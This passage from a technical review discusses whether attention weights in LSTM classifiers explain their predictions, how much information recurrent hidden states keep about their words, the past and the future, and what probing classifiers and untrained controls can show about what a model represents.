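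### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but criticized the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had set these by hand, separately for each text, although the trained attention module might never produce them. An average IMDB film review has 179 weights, which the classifier reduces to a single number, so one would expect many combinations to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention may provide one explanation among several, so finding another doesn't make it false.

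The last point depends on what an explanation is for. If it only has to be plausible, meaning convincing to a person, several can be acceptable at once. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that very different attention weights are a problem for a faithful explanation if a trained model can produce them.

They first gave every state the same weight to check whether the tasks need attention at all. On SST this lowered F1 (a score that combines the share of the model's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds) only from 0.831 to 0.822. On two news datasets F1 fell by less than 0.01, and they excluded both from further tests.

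Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained adversaries, complete LSTM classifiers that had to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. The adversaries succeeded, although their weights couldn't diverge from the original's as freely as weights set by hand. To test whether the adversaries' weights still contained information about words, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave various sets of weights to a simple classifier that processes each word without context. The table shows this classifier's F1.

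| Source of the weights | SST | IMDB | Diabetes | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.812 | 0.863 | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Learned by the word-level classifier | 0.817 | 0.888 | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Original LSTM | 0.824 | 0.905 | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Adversarial LSTM | 0.592 | 0.700 | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The original LSTM's weights helped a model that sees only individual words, so they must pick out useful words more often than chance. On the anemia dataset, the adversary's weights had stayed closer to the original ones, which may explain why they worked just as well. The gain on SST is slight. Because the weights come from a network that has read the whole text, they may also pass some context to the word-level classifier.

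Wiegreffe and Pinter take the adversaries' poor results as support for ordinary attention. The adversarial LSTMs had F1 scores of 0.815 on SST and 0.905 on IMDB, even though their attention weights were almost useless to a word-level classifier. Their recurrent layers must therefore have carried the evidence from the useful words to states at other positions. Since an LSTM can do this without losing accuracy, accurate predictions don't guarantee that a state represents its own word. In a footnote, Wiegreffe and Pinter assume that a word typically affects its own state "to a noticeable degree", but they did not measure this.

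### A missing incentive to keep the word

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, centred the dispute on the assumption that a hidden state still identifies its own word. Training a classifier rewards only the correct label and doesn't reward the state at "film" for recording that word, so the network can filter the word out or overwrite it with context.

In his doctoral thesis, *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, Tutek (2022) named two ways a hidden state can fail to identify its own word. In "lateral information leakage", context from neighbouring states overpowers the current word. In "vertical information blockage", the gates erase the word on its way from the embedding to the state. A blocked word, by this definition, never enters the state or soon disappears from it, which differs from a word that is present but unreadable.

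Tutek and Šnajder placed all the attention on one word's hidden state at a time and recorded the probability that the classifier gave to its prediction. In the ordinary model, almost any word of an SST example, including words with no sentiment of their own, produced nearly the same confident prediction as the whole sentence. Most of the model's hidden states in effect encode the prediction for the whole sentence, which is why redistributing the attention weights changes the output so little.

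### Mutual information between cluster labels

To measure how much a state reveals about its own word, Tutek and Šnajder adapted a method from *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2019). Voita and colleagues collected 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent words and word pieces, grouped their vectors at each layer into 10,000 clusters, and estimated the mutual information between cluster and word.

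The LSTM version uses up to a million occurrences of 1,000 words. The k-means algorithm sorts their embeddings into 1,000 clusters by distance, and separately does the same for their hidden states. This gives each occurrence an embedding label and a state label. The score is the mutual information between the two labels, computed from how often each pair occurs.

With 1,000 labels, the result can't exceed $\log 1{,}000$, which is 6.9 nats or 10.0 bits. The actual limit is the entropy of the embedding labels, which is lower because a few words make up much of any text. If the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the entropy of 1,000 words is about 5.2 nats, or 7.5 bits. Tutek and Šnajder don't state their unit, but if it is nats, their best score on SST, 5.06, is close to this limit.

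As with binning, too few samples inflate the estimate. There are a million possible pairs of labels, but all of SST contains only about 160,000 words. If 100,000 occurrences had the word frequencies just described, and their states were split into 1,000 equally large clusters unrelated to the words, the true information would be zero but the estimate would average about 1.4 nats. Voita and colleagues warn that such estimates are difficult with finite samples, and checked their results with other methods. It is safer to use the scores to compare models on the same words than to treat them as absolute amounts. Even then, the gaps between models look smaller than they are, because chance inflates low scores more than high ones.

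Clustering also hides any information that has little effect on the distance between states. Suppose each state has two components, one that is +10 or −10 depending on the context and one that is +1 or −1 depending on the word. If k-means divides these states into two clusters, it will split them by context, and the estimated information about the word will be zero, even though the second component identifies the word perfectly. Multiplying that component by 20 makes k-means split the states by word instead, which raises the estimate to 1 bit without changing the information in the states.

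### Four ways to keep the word in the state

Tutek and Šnajder tried four changes to the classifier. Writing $r_t$ for the LSTM's output at word $t$, concatenation places the embedding beside it, so the state becomes $[r_t; e_t]$. A residual connection adds the two vectors, $h_t = r_t + e_t$. Tying leaves the architecture alone and adds a penalty to the training objective for the distance between state and embedding:

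$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - e_t\rVert^2$$

Here $T$ is the number of words and $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The last remedy, masked-word prediction, gives the network a second task. It selects 15% of the words at random, hides most of them, and trains the network to predict the original words from the states at those positions.

The table shows the results with additive attention. The information scores are for the 1,000 most frequent words. The other columns show how many F1 points (out of 100) a trained model lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled its attention weights.

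| Dataset | Information: base | Residual | Tying | Masking | Points lost: base | Concatenation | Tying | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 | 5.06 | 4.87 | 3.66 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 1.94 | 5.47 | 4.08 | 3.85 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 | 4.35 | 3.99 | 3.68 | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 2.46 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 3.73 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
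| Anemia | 3.71 | 5.25 | 4.24 | 4.02 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

With its own attention weights, the tied model was about as accurate as the base model on SST, at 83.5 against 84.2. Tutek and Šnajder conclude that attention weights fail as explanations probably because the models lack a word-level objective. They consider a model easier to interpret if its decisions change readily when its attention weights are changed, because fewer alternative explanations are then compatible with its prediction.

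### Retention alone is not enough

Concatenation is the cleanest test of this conclusion because the state contains the complete embedding by construction, so clustering isn't needed to show that the word is there. If attention were unimportant because the state had lost the word, concatenation should make attention important. In four of the five datasets, shuffling the attention weights reduced the concatenated model's performance by about as much as the base model's, or less. The drop doubled only on 20 Newsgroups, and even there it hardly changed with dot-product attention (37.1 points against 36.8).

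The residual model's states also identify their words well but still reflect much of the prediction for the whole sentence. The model had the highest information score on every dataset except IMDB. Tutek and Šnajder left its shuffling results out of the table because they were consistently comparable to those of concatenation, but they do report the average probability that its individual states gave to the correct prediction. On SST this was 0.685, compared with 0.712 in the base model and 0.586 with tying.

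*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that Jain and Wallace and their critics relied mainly on experiments. In this case, algebra is enough. With concatenation, a single-state verdict has one part for each half of the state:

$$u_t = w_r^{\top}r_t + w_e^{\top}e_t + b$$

Training can set $w_e$ close to zero. The classifier then ignores the embedding, and attention matters exactly as much as it did without it.

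Tying penalizes the distance between a hidden state and its word's embedding. To reduce that distance, the network has to keep the word and remove whatever else the state contains, including its classification of the sentence. Each state then contains less information about the other words, so it matters which state receives the attention weight. Removing context seems to explain the results better than retaining the word does. The information scores are also weak independent evidence for tying, because the penalty reduces the same kind of distance that k-means uses to form its clusters.

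Masked-word prediction has more mixed effects. With dot-product attention, shuffling lowered the masked model's performance by 5.4 points on SST and 18.5 on IMDB, compared with 6.5 and 22.9 for the base model. Tutek and Šnajder report information scores only for additive attention, so their results don't show whether masking also failed to raise the information with dot-product attention. The task is an odd way to encourage retention, because when it hides a word, the state at that position can get information about it only from neighbouring words. A high information score may therefore reflect inference from context rather than retention of the word.

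A network's fragility when its attention weights are shuffled is also limited evidence that its heat maps explain its decisions. Such a heat map needs hidden states that differ from one another and match their own words, and shuffling tests only whether they differ. If each state were the embedding of the previous word, shuffling would do as much damage as if each were the embedding of its own word, but every heat map would be off by one word. When the network relied on "brilliant" in "a brilliant film", the heat map would highlight "film".

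The attention weight $\alpha_t$ alone doesn't measure how much state $t$ contributes to the classifier's score. The contribution is $\alpha_t u_t$, so a state with a large weight contributes nothing if its own score $u_t$ is zero. This may be why Serrano and Smith could more accurately predict which words mattered from weights combined with their gradients than from weights alone, as *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports.

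### Making the states less alike

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, attacked the similarity between states directly. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each state of a text and the mean of all its states:

$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\cos(h_t, \bar{h})$$

Conicity is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way. For ordinary LSTMs on 14 tasks it was between 0.43 and 0.77, far above the values for vectors in random directions. On SST it was 0.68, against 0.25 for random vectors. Mohankumar and colleagues describe the states as lying in a narrow cone, so that any weighted average of them is much the same.

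A cosine of 0.68 corresponds to an angle of 47 degrees, which is not very narrow. Conicity can also be high even when the attention weights matter. Adding the same long vector to every state in every text brings conicity close to 1, but it shifts each weighted average by exactly that vector, whatever the weights are. Changing the constants in the classifier and the attention module cancels the shift, so the weights matter as much as before. Conicity therefore needs support from experiments that change the weights, and Mohankumar and colleagues found that shuffling the weights made little difference to the ordinary LSTM on several datasets.

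They proposed two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new state the part that lies along the mean of the earlier states. The diversity LSTM keeps the standard design and adds a conicity penalty to the training objective, which cut conicity to 0.20 on SST. Neither remedy refers to the embedding or requires the state to preserve its word. Even so, shuffling the attention weights now changed the output substantially, which fits the view that keeping states distinct matters more than having each one retain its word.

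The diversity LSTM's attention also fell on more sensible words. In Yelp reviews, punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens but received 28.6% of the ordinary LSTM's attention and 3.1% of the diversity LSTM's. For SST, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate model to select a minimal set of words from which the classifier could still make its prediction. These words received 35% of the attention in the ordinary LSTM and 62% in the diversity LSTM, although the diversity LSTM's sets were shorter. Annotators who compared heat maps from the two models preferred the diversity LSTM's in 62% to 99% of cases, depending on the task.

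Hidden states can be distinct without losing context. In the simplest of the bAbI question-answering tasks, a context-free classifier reached 42% accuracy and the diversity LSTM 100%. On questions about CNN news articles, though, the diversity LSTM's accuracy was 58.2%, down from 63.1% for the ordinary LSTM. Tutek and Šnajder tested tying only on binary classification, which may not show whether tied states keep context. In Mohankumar and colleagues' experiments on one such task, SST, a context-free classifier came within 2 points of the LSTM, so a model loses little accuracy there if its states lose most of their context.

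### Later results on tying

*Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) extended the experiments to more kinds of recurrent network. Tying again made models more sensitive to changes in their weights, by 14 F1 points on average, and increased the attention on words relevant to the task by 53.6%. Tutek reports that tying raised the information scores consistently, while the gains from masked-word prediction were uneven and varied widely between training runs.

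The thesis also compares attention with a list of 6,800 words that express positive or negative opinions. On SST, the base models gave these words about 25% of their attention, the tied models 38%, and the models with concatenation 34%. Concatenation therefore shifted the heat maps considerably toward the words that people would pick, but in the earlier experiments it had barely increased the performance lost to shuffling on SST. This means a heat map can become more plausible without becoming much more faithful. *Staying True to Your Word* blurs the distinction between plausible and faithful by defining a faithful distribution as one that favours the words a human reader would judge relevant.

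Adding layers makes the problem worse. In preliminary tests by Tutek and Šnajder, shuffling the attention weights lowered the base model's score on SST by 5.0 points with one LSTM layer, 1.2 with two and 0.7 with three. With tying, the drop shrank only from 18.0 to 13.9 points. Each extra layer can mix the words together further before attention is applied to the states.

Jukić and colleagues found that tying and the conicity penalty also bring other explanation methods, which assign importance directly to the input words, into closer agreement. For an LSTM on SST, the average correlation between methods rose from 0.65 to 0.86 with tying and to 0.90 with the conicity penalty, although on IMDB the conicity penalty lowered it from 0.72 to 0.64. They conclude that entangled states cause both the disagreement and the failure of attention, but still describe the faithfulness of attention as an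 open question. Tying also makes the model simpler, which partly explains the increase in agreement. If every state were equal to its word's embedding, then for fixed attention weights the output would be a sum of one term per word, and most reasonable methods would agree on how much each term contributes.

### A missing word may be at another position

A low information score at a word's own position may mean that the network has lost the word or that it has stored it in another state. In a bidirectional LSTM, the forward state one position later and the backward state one position earlier also receive information about the word. Zhang and Bowman's classifiers could identify nearby words from a single state, so it is plausible that the word is stored in a neighboring one. The word may also be in the cell state, with a closed output gate keeping it out of the hidden state.

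Voita and colleagues observed something similar in a Transformer trained to predict masked words. Information about a token's identity decreased through the lower layers at the token's own position, then increased again in the top two. By the data processing inequality, the vectors at other positions must have contained the missing information, or at least enough context to infer the token. In a Transformer trained to predict the next word, the information decreased and did not recover.

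Tutek and Šnajder's scores pair each word only with its own state, so they can't distinguish information that was lost from information that moved to other states. To do so, one could repeat the estimate between each word and states one, two or more positions away, and train a decoder on all the states of a text together. If the decoder recovers a word that its own state doesn't reveal, the information has moved. The attention heat map is misleading in either case, but a classifier with attention can still use information that has moved, because attention covers every state in the text.

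## When losing information helps prediction

If a decoder that reads every state of a text can't recover a word, the network has probably lost that word, but the word may not have been useful for prediction. The network that stores coin tosses as binary digits retains its whole history, but that history doesn't help predict the next toss, so a network with no memory would predict just as well. Whether a loss matters depends on how much the lost information could have helped predict the rest of the sequence or, in a classifier, the label.

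### Predictive information

Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, define predictive information as the mutual information between the past and the future of a sequence. Let $H(T)$ be the entropy of $T$ consecutive items from a source whose statistics stay the same over time. A past of $T$ items and a future of $T'$ items then share

$$I(X_{\text{past}};X_{\text{future}}) = H(T) + H(T') - H(T+T').$$

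For fair coin tosses, the predictive information is $T + T' - (T+T') = 0$ bits. If the source tosses a coin once and repeats the result forever, all three entropies are 1 bit, so the predictive information is $1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ bit.

The entropy of a long sequence grows roughly in proportion to its length, and the proportional part cancels in the formula. The remainder grows more slowly than the length of the past, so as the past gets longer, a smaller share of its information helps predict the future. Depending on the source, the remainder can level off, grow logarithmically, or grow as a power of the length. It can grow logarithmically when the observer has a fixed number of unknown quantities to learn. For a coin of unknown bias, for example, observing four times as many tosses adds about one bit. Bialek and colleagues saw hints that language shows power-law growth, and measurements by Chen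 and colleagues on books and Wikipedia articles agree.

### The information bottleneck

A recording of speech has far more entropy than its transcript. If only the words matter, most of the recording is dispensable, but if the speaker's identity matters, some of the rest has to stay. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, turned this into an optimisation problem: compress one variable while keeping what it reveals about another. For a recurrent state $Z$ that has read the past, the problem is to minimise

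$$I(Z;X_{\text{past}}) - \beta\, I(Z;X_{\text{future}}).$$

In a classifier, the label takes the place of the future. The constant $\beta$ is the number of bits about the past that one bit about the future is worth. By the data processing inequality, a state can't hold more information about the future than about the past, so for any $\beta$ up to 1 a state that records nothing is optimal. As $\beta$ grows, the best state becomes more detailed. The best states for all values of $\beta$ trace a curve called the optimal frontier. A state lies on the frontier if no other state with the same amount of information about the past has more information about the future.

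The frontier is easy to calculate for a source in which each number is 0.9 times the last one plus fresh Gaussian noise, with an overall variance of 1. Only the latest number helps with prediction, and it explains 81% of the variance of the next. A noisy copy of the latest number that holds $I$ bits about it explains a share $1-2^{-2I}$ of its variance, and therefore $0.81\,(1-2^{-2I})$ of the variance of the next number. The frontier is

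$$I_{\text{future}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 - 0.81\,(1-2^{-2I_{\text{past}}})\right).$$

A state with one bit about the past can hold up to 0.67 bits about the future, one with two bits up to 1.03, and one with three bits up to 1.15. No state can exceed 1.20, the predictive information of the source. Suppose a coin toss arrives with every number. A state with one bit about the latest number and one bit about the latest toss holds two bits about the past but only 0.67 about the future. This is below the frontier value of 1.03 because half of the state's information is about the toss, which doesn't help predict the future.

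### Recurrent networks on a noisy oscillator

Dong and colleagues asked whether trained recurrent networks lie on this frontier. They took their source from earlier work on the salamander retina, where the responses of some neurons came close to the optimum. It simulates a weight on a spring that random forces push about:

$$x_{t+\Delta} = x_t + v_t\Delta, \qquad v_{t+\Delta} = (1-\Gamma\Delta)\,v_t - \omega^2 x_t\Delta + \xi_t\sqrt{D\Delta}$$

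Here $x$ is the position, $v$ the velocity and $\xi_t$ a Gaussian random number drawn anew at each step. With the settings used, friction removes a third of the velocity at every step. The earlier history does not improve a forecast made from the present position and velocity. All the variables are Gaussian, so the exact frontier is known.

Dong and colleagues trained simple recurrent networks, GRUs and LSTMs, each with 32 hidden units, to predict the next step. To make the information finite, they added Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the hidden state before the output layer read it. Each unit's value stays between −1 and 1, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ the output layer can get at most 1.2 bits from each unit. The recurrence continued from the noise-free state, so the network could carry forward more information than the output layer could read. The researchers trained some networks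 with this noise and added it to the others only when measuring them.

The comparison depends on the estimates, so they tested them on the optimal states, whose information they could calculate exactly, and the estimates matched the exact values. Because the noise was known, they could also calculate upper and lower bounds on the information about the past. For information about the future, they relied on the contrastive estimate, which was more accurate and less variable than two other estimates of its kind.

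The normally trained networks fell well short of the frontier, while those trained with noise came close to it. The simple networks did better than the LSTMs. Dong and colleagues suspect the LSTMs were harder to optimise. Training the networks to identify states up to 30 steps ahead, instead of predicting the next value, hardly changed the result. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, reduced the information in the state but did not change the frontier that the networks could reach.

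Dong and colleagues conclude that normal training extracts information about the past that is irrelevant to the future. Their measurements support this, but the measured information also depends on the scale of the state's components. For the source with the factor 0.9, suppose a state has two components, the useful latest number shrunk to a tenth of its size and an irrelevant number at full size. Without noise, the output layer can multiply the useful number by ten, so shrinking it does not harm prediction. With noise of 0.1 on both components, the state holds 3.8 bits about the past and 0.37 about the future. Exchanging the two sizes leaves the 3.8 bits unchanged but raises the information about the future to 1.17 bits. Unlike training with noise, normal training does not favor the second arrangement over the first.

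The comparison at equal noise fits this explanation, because the networks trained with noise held more information about both the future and the past. They had learned to make better use of a noisy state rather than to forget. The oscillator also supplied unlimited training data, so irrelevant information could not lead to overfitting.

### Sketches and small datasets

Dong and colleagues also trained LSTMs with 512 units on people's sketches of sheep, each a sequence of pen positions. Unlike in the earlier experiments, these networks could overfit. Nobody knows the optimal frontier for these sketches, but the networks trained with noise again held more information about the future, for a given amount about the past, than those trained without it. With the larger training set, noise barely changed the average fit to new sketches but made the fit vary less between training runs.

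With only 100 training drawings, the state gained no more information about the future once it held about 4 nats (5.8 bits) about the past. Every network eventually overfitted, but the noisier ones did so later. Judged by eye, networks near 4 nats also produced the best new sheep drawings, while those with much more or much less information tended to produce nonsense.

A larger test used quick sketches of eleven kinds of object, including apples, vans and camels. Dong and colleagues trained one network per kind and assigned each new sketch to the kind whose network gave it the highest probability. Noise improved the fit to new sketches when each network had 100 training sketches. It no longer helped with 5,000, but the networks could lose much of their information about the past without fitting new sketches noticeably worse. Some noise improved classification at most dataset sizes, and the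 best amount fell as the data grew.

Irrelevant information may build up most in the states at early time steps. In *Multiway Multislice PHATE*, Xie, Kohler-Voinov and colleagues (2024) followed a 20-unit LSTM as it learned to tell the direction of a monkey's reach from recordings of the monkey's neurons. The network began to overfit after about 90 passes through the training data. From then on, its units became more varied at early time steps, but the states at those steps did not become more informative about the direction. The researchers measured variety by how spread out the units were in a map of their activity, which doesn't give an amount of information in bits.

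### Hidden states that can be counted

Kopp, Pernkopf and Geiger (2026), in *Compression Through Time*, made the information finite without adding noise. Their LSTMs compute the usual hidden state, normalise it, and replace every component with its sign. A layer of ten units then has only 1,024 possible hidden states. Because the input determines the hidden state, the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the hidden state:

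$$I(X;h_t) = H(h_t) - H(h_t|X) = H(h_t)$$

Counting how often each pattern occurs on test data gives a good estimate of this entropy. On many classification tasks, the entropy rose as the network read the sequence, then fell over the last time steps. This happened within a single reading of the input by a trained network, whereas Guan and colleagues had seen information rise and fall over the course of an LSTM's training.

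Kopp and colleagues attribute the fall at the last step to the training objective. A classifier's loss is lowest when all examples of a class share the pattern that best fits their label. If each of two equally common classes had a single pattern, the entropy would be 1 bit. To test this explanation, they adjusted artificial ten-component states directly, without a network to produce them, and the states of each class collapsed into one pattern. When they added a penalty for separating states that had started close together, more patterns remained, even where accuracy did not drop. Compression at the last step should therefore be strongest when the classes are easy to separate.

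This doesn't explain why the entropy falls before the last step, when the network doesn't have to output a label yet. An LSTM uses the same weights at every step, so a weight change that compresses the last state also affects earlier steps with similar inputs and states. To test this, Kopp and colleagues generated sequences of 150 numbers from two random processes that differ only in how each number depends on the one three steps back. Some networks received an extra input that switched on at the end of the sequence, which distinguished it from earlier steps. The table shows averages over five networks.

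| End signal | Entropy at step 140 | Entropy at step 150 | Training passes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 bits | 3.5 bits | 97 |
| Last step only | 5.2 bits | 3.4 bits | 53 |
| Last ten steps | 5.3 bits | 2.5 bits | 59 |

Without a signal, the hidden state had lost its variety by step 140. With a one-step signal, it still had 5.2 bits at that step and ended at about the same value as without the signal. The signal contains no information about the class, so the task can't have required the early compression. Networks with a signal also seemed to learn faster, although training times without one varied widely.

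Kopp and colleagues also replaced parts of the sequences with white noise. Networks trained on sequences that ended in an informative stretch compressed during informative stretches, and networks trained on sequences that ended in noise did the opposite, as the explanation predicts. But when the researchers removed only the feature that distinguishes the classes, the networks generally compressed during informative stretches and expanded during the others. Compression was still stronger in the kind of stretch that had ended the training sequences. The researchers don't know why the two kinds of uninformative stretch gave different results, so similarity between time steps is probably only part of the cause.

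### Compression and spare capacity

Compression also has a drawback, because a hidden state with fewer patterns gives the next step less information. Kopp and colleagues trained 30 networks for each setting, left out the worst three, and compared test accuracy with the entropy of the hidden state averaged over the sequence. The table shows the correlations, which combine networks with and without a one-step end signal.

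| Task | One layer | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, as pen strokes | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Satellite image series | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Electric devices | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| Synthetic sequences of 30 steps | 0.39 | 0.07 |

All the correlations are positive, and those of 0.31 or more are statistically significant. Networks that compressed less generalised somewhat better. The end signal may explain some of this. In one-layer networks it raised both entropy and accuracy on the digits and the synthetic sequences, and Kopp and colleagues suggest that it may help a network use its hidden state for memory during the sequence and for classification at the end. The two-layer networks on the satellite task give the clearest test of the relationship, because the signal did not change their average accuracy or significantly change their entropy.

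They conclude that compression harms networks that are short of capacity and may help those with spare capacity. Their experiments support only the first claim, since by their own account all their networks were too small for their tasks. The sheep drawings offer some support for the second claim, because an LSTM with 512 units had only 100 training examples.

These entropies measure only the LSTM's binary hidden state and leave out its cell state, which remains continuous. A fall from 5.2 to 3.4 bits means that the hidden state takes fewer patterns, but the lost distinctions may still exist in the cell state and reappear when the output gate changes. A decoder trained on the cell state at steps 140 and 150 could check this. The entropy also covers the whole input up to a given step, so it doesn't show whether the hidden state has lost old inputs or recent ones.

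### The dispute over feedforward networks

In the dispute over feedforward networks, "compression" means that layers lose information about the input during training. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, attributed the compression they saw in small tanh networks to the randomness of training on small batches, and believed it largely explained the absence of overfitting. But compression was not always useful in their experiments, because layers trained on only 5% of the possible inputs also lost information about the label.

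Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, disputed both the cause and the benefit of compression. A single tanh unit with a Gaussian input reproduces the effect. As its weight grows during training, its output first spreads over more of the 30 bins, then concentrates in the two outermost ones, and the estimated information falls to about 1 bit. The true information is infinite throughout. Networks trained on all their data at once, without randomness, compressed just as much. Some tanh networks compressed and still overfitted, while linear networks generalised well without compressing.

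Both sides have gained support since then. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a mathematical link between the bottleneck and the error on new data, so limiting information is one way to control that error. Spiridonov and colleagues cite an analysis that found both phases in VGG16, a much larger image network. On the other side, Lorenzen and colleagues cite later work by Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi that found no compression phase in ensembles of infinitely wide networks. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the compression in the tanh networks to randomness added by the measurement. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* takes a middle position, finding that compression doesn't require saturating units but that only compression in the last layer was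 associated with better generalisation.

*Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (Nothnagel and Geiger, 2026) is the most careful recent test. Nothnagel and Geiger trained 375 networks with binary units, and almost all the layers they measured were small enough for counting to be reliable, which means about ten units with 10,000 samples. Compression was common, and in most experiments the information fell by at least a quarter from its peak. Its relation to accuracy varied with the task and the architecture. Of 19 comparisons, 12 showed significantly better accuracy where the layer held more information, four showed significantly better accuracy where it held less, and three showed no clear relation. Nothnagel and Geiger point out that a layer can compress by discarding irrelevant information or by losing information about the task, and that the total amount of information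 doesn't distinguish the two.

Compression occurs in some networks, but how much they compress doesn't predict how well they generalise. The results for recurrent networks are consistent with this. Limiting information helped Dong and colleagues' networks when data were scarce, while Kopp and colleagues' small LSTMs did better when their hidden states were more varied.

One of Saxe and colleagues' experiments suggests that it is better to measure information about relevant and irrelevant inputs separately than to measure only the total. They gave a linear network 30 inputs that determined the answer and 70 that were pure noise. The network's total information about the input showed no compression phase. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, but information about the 30 relevant ones increased, so the total hid forgetting that ought to help. The same design would work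 for an LSTM that reads a predictable signal alongside an unpredictable one. Measuring the information about each signal at every delay, in both the hidden and the cell state, would show whether the network loses information about the useless signal faster than about the useful one.

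## From information in the state to claims about what the model represents

If such a measurement shows that an LSTM's state carries plenty of information about the useful signal and none about the useless one, it doesn't necessarily follow that the network represents the first signal and not the second. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) reports that researchers often make this kind of inference, taking a decoder's success as a sign of a good representation and its failure as a sign that the property is absent.

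If a decoder recovers information from the hidden state, we can conclude that the network represents it only if we assume that an untrained network wouldn't have scored as well and that later computation uses the information. If the decoder fails, we can conclude that the network doesn't represent the information only if we assume that the decoder could have read it if it were there, and that it isn't in another layer, at another position or in the cell state. Each of these assumptions has failed in at least one experiment.

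### Carrying information and using it

*Representation in large language models* (2025) describes three criteria that Harding proposed in 2023 for saying that a language-processing network represents a property. One is that the network uses the information in its activations to perform its task. Another is that the network can misrepresent the property, so that representation explains its successes and misrepresentation explains its failures. The 2025 paper drops the misrepresentation requirement and objects that tying representation to a task makes the resulting claims less general. That objection matters little here because experiments on recurrent networks mostly test one task at a time.

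If an untrained network scores as well as a trained one, the score is no evidence that training built the memory. The trained network may still use that memory, which this comparison does not test. The readout of an echo state network, for example, uses information that random recurrent weights preserve.

### Information the task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained bidirectional LSTMs to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some of these networks only on sentence pairs with both main verbs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a classifier to use the LSTM's final state to tell whether other sentences were in the past or present tense. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% for LSTMs trained on an equally large ordinary sample and 50% for guessing. The results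 for whether the direct object was singular or plural were also close, at 72.8% and 72.7%.

A little variation in tense may have remained in the restricted training data, since the automatic labels agreed with the benchmark's own in only 89% of cases. But the recurrence seems mostly to have passed along information already in the word embeddings, which came from a model pretrained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started the embeddings from random values, accuracy on tense fell from 74.6% to 63.0% for LSTMs trained on the full dataset. The ordinary LSTM's 80.4% accuracy is therefore not evidence that it uses tense, though it may.

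A network can also fail to use information it needs. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examined a bidirectional LSTM trained to restore missing suffixes in Basque. Even when the network predicted the wrong suffix, classifiers could largely recover the information required for the right one from its state. The classifiers had two hidden layers, so they may have extracted information that the network's output layer could not.

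### An order-book model and its untrained twin

An untrained control makes a large difference in *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model for Limit Order Books* (Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues, 2026). They trained a 13-layer Mamba-3 model on stock-market messages, each reporting a new order, a cancellation or a trade. The model never receives the order book, which lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price, but the book can be derived from the messages.

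They mainly looked for order-flow imbalance, the net buying pressure over the last 500 messages. They trained linear decoders on the model's recurrent state and on the state of a second model with the same architecture but random weights. The table shows the share of variance the decoders explained on trading days they weren't trained on.

| Quantity | Trained model | Random twin |
|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance | 0.59 | 0.01 |
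| Traded volume | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Price volatility | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Gap between best buying and selling prices | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Orders waiting in the book | 0.38 | 0.09 |

The score for order-flow imbalance is better evidence of learning than the score for the price gap, even though the price gap's 0.83 is the highest. The model's twin with random weights already reaches about half of that 0.83, because recent messages partly repeat the current prices and even a random recurrence preserves some of that information. For order-flow imbalance, the twin scores almost zero. A decoder that read the current order book directly reached only 0.12 for the imbalance, so the model must have accumulated it from the messages.

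Mohl and colleagues also traced the state back to the messages that produced it, which is possible because a state space model's state is a sum of one contribution per token. Across all layers combined, the newest message accounted for 58% of the total size of these contributions, and the last 50 messages for 77%. The decoded imbalance depended much more on older messages, with the newest message supplying 7% of it and the last 56 messages supplying half.

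The 58% covers all 13 layers, but the decoder read only layer 3, so these figures don't show that the state mostly describes the present and holds the slow signal in a small part of itself. In layer 3, the newest message accounts for 10% of the state, and half of the state comes from the last 61 messages, as is roughly true of the signal. Most of the weight on the newest message comes from layer 10. Size is also a poor measure of information, since a message could make a large change to the state that is nearly the same for every message.

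The model's tally of order flow gives less weight to older messages, drawing half of its value from the last 56. The true imbalance counts all 500 messages equally, so if they matter equally on average, a perfect tally would draw half of its value from the last 250.

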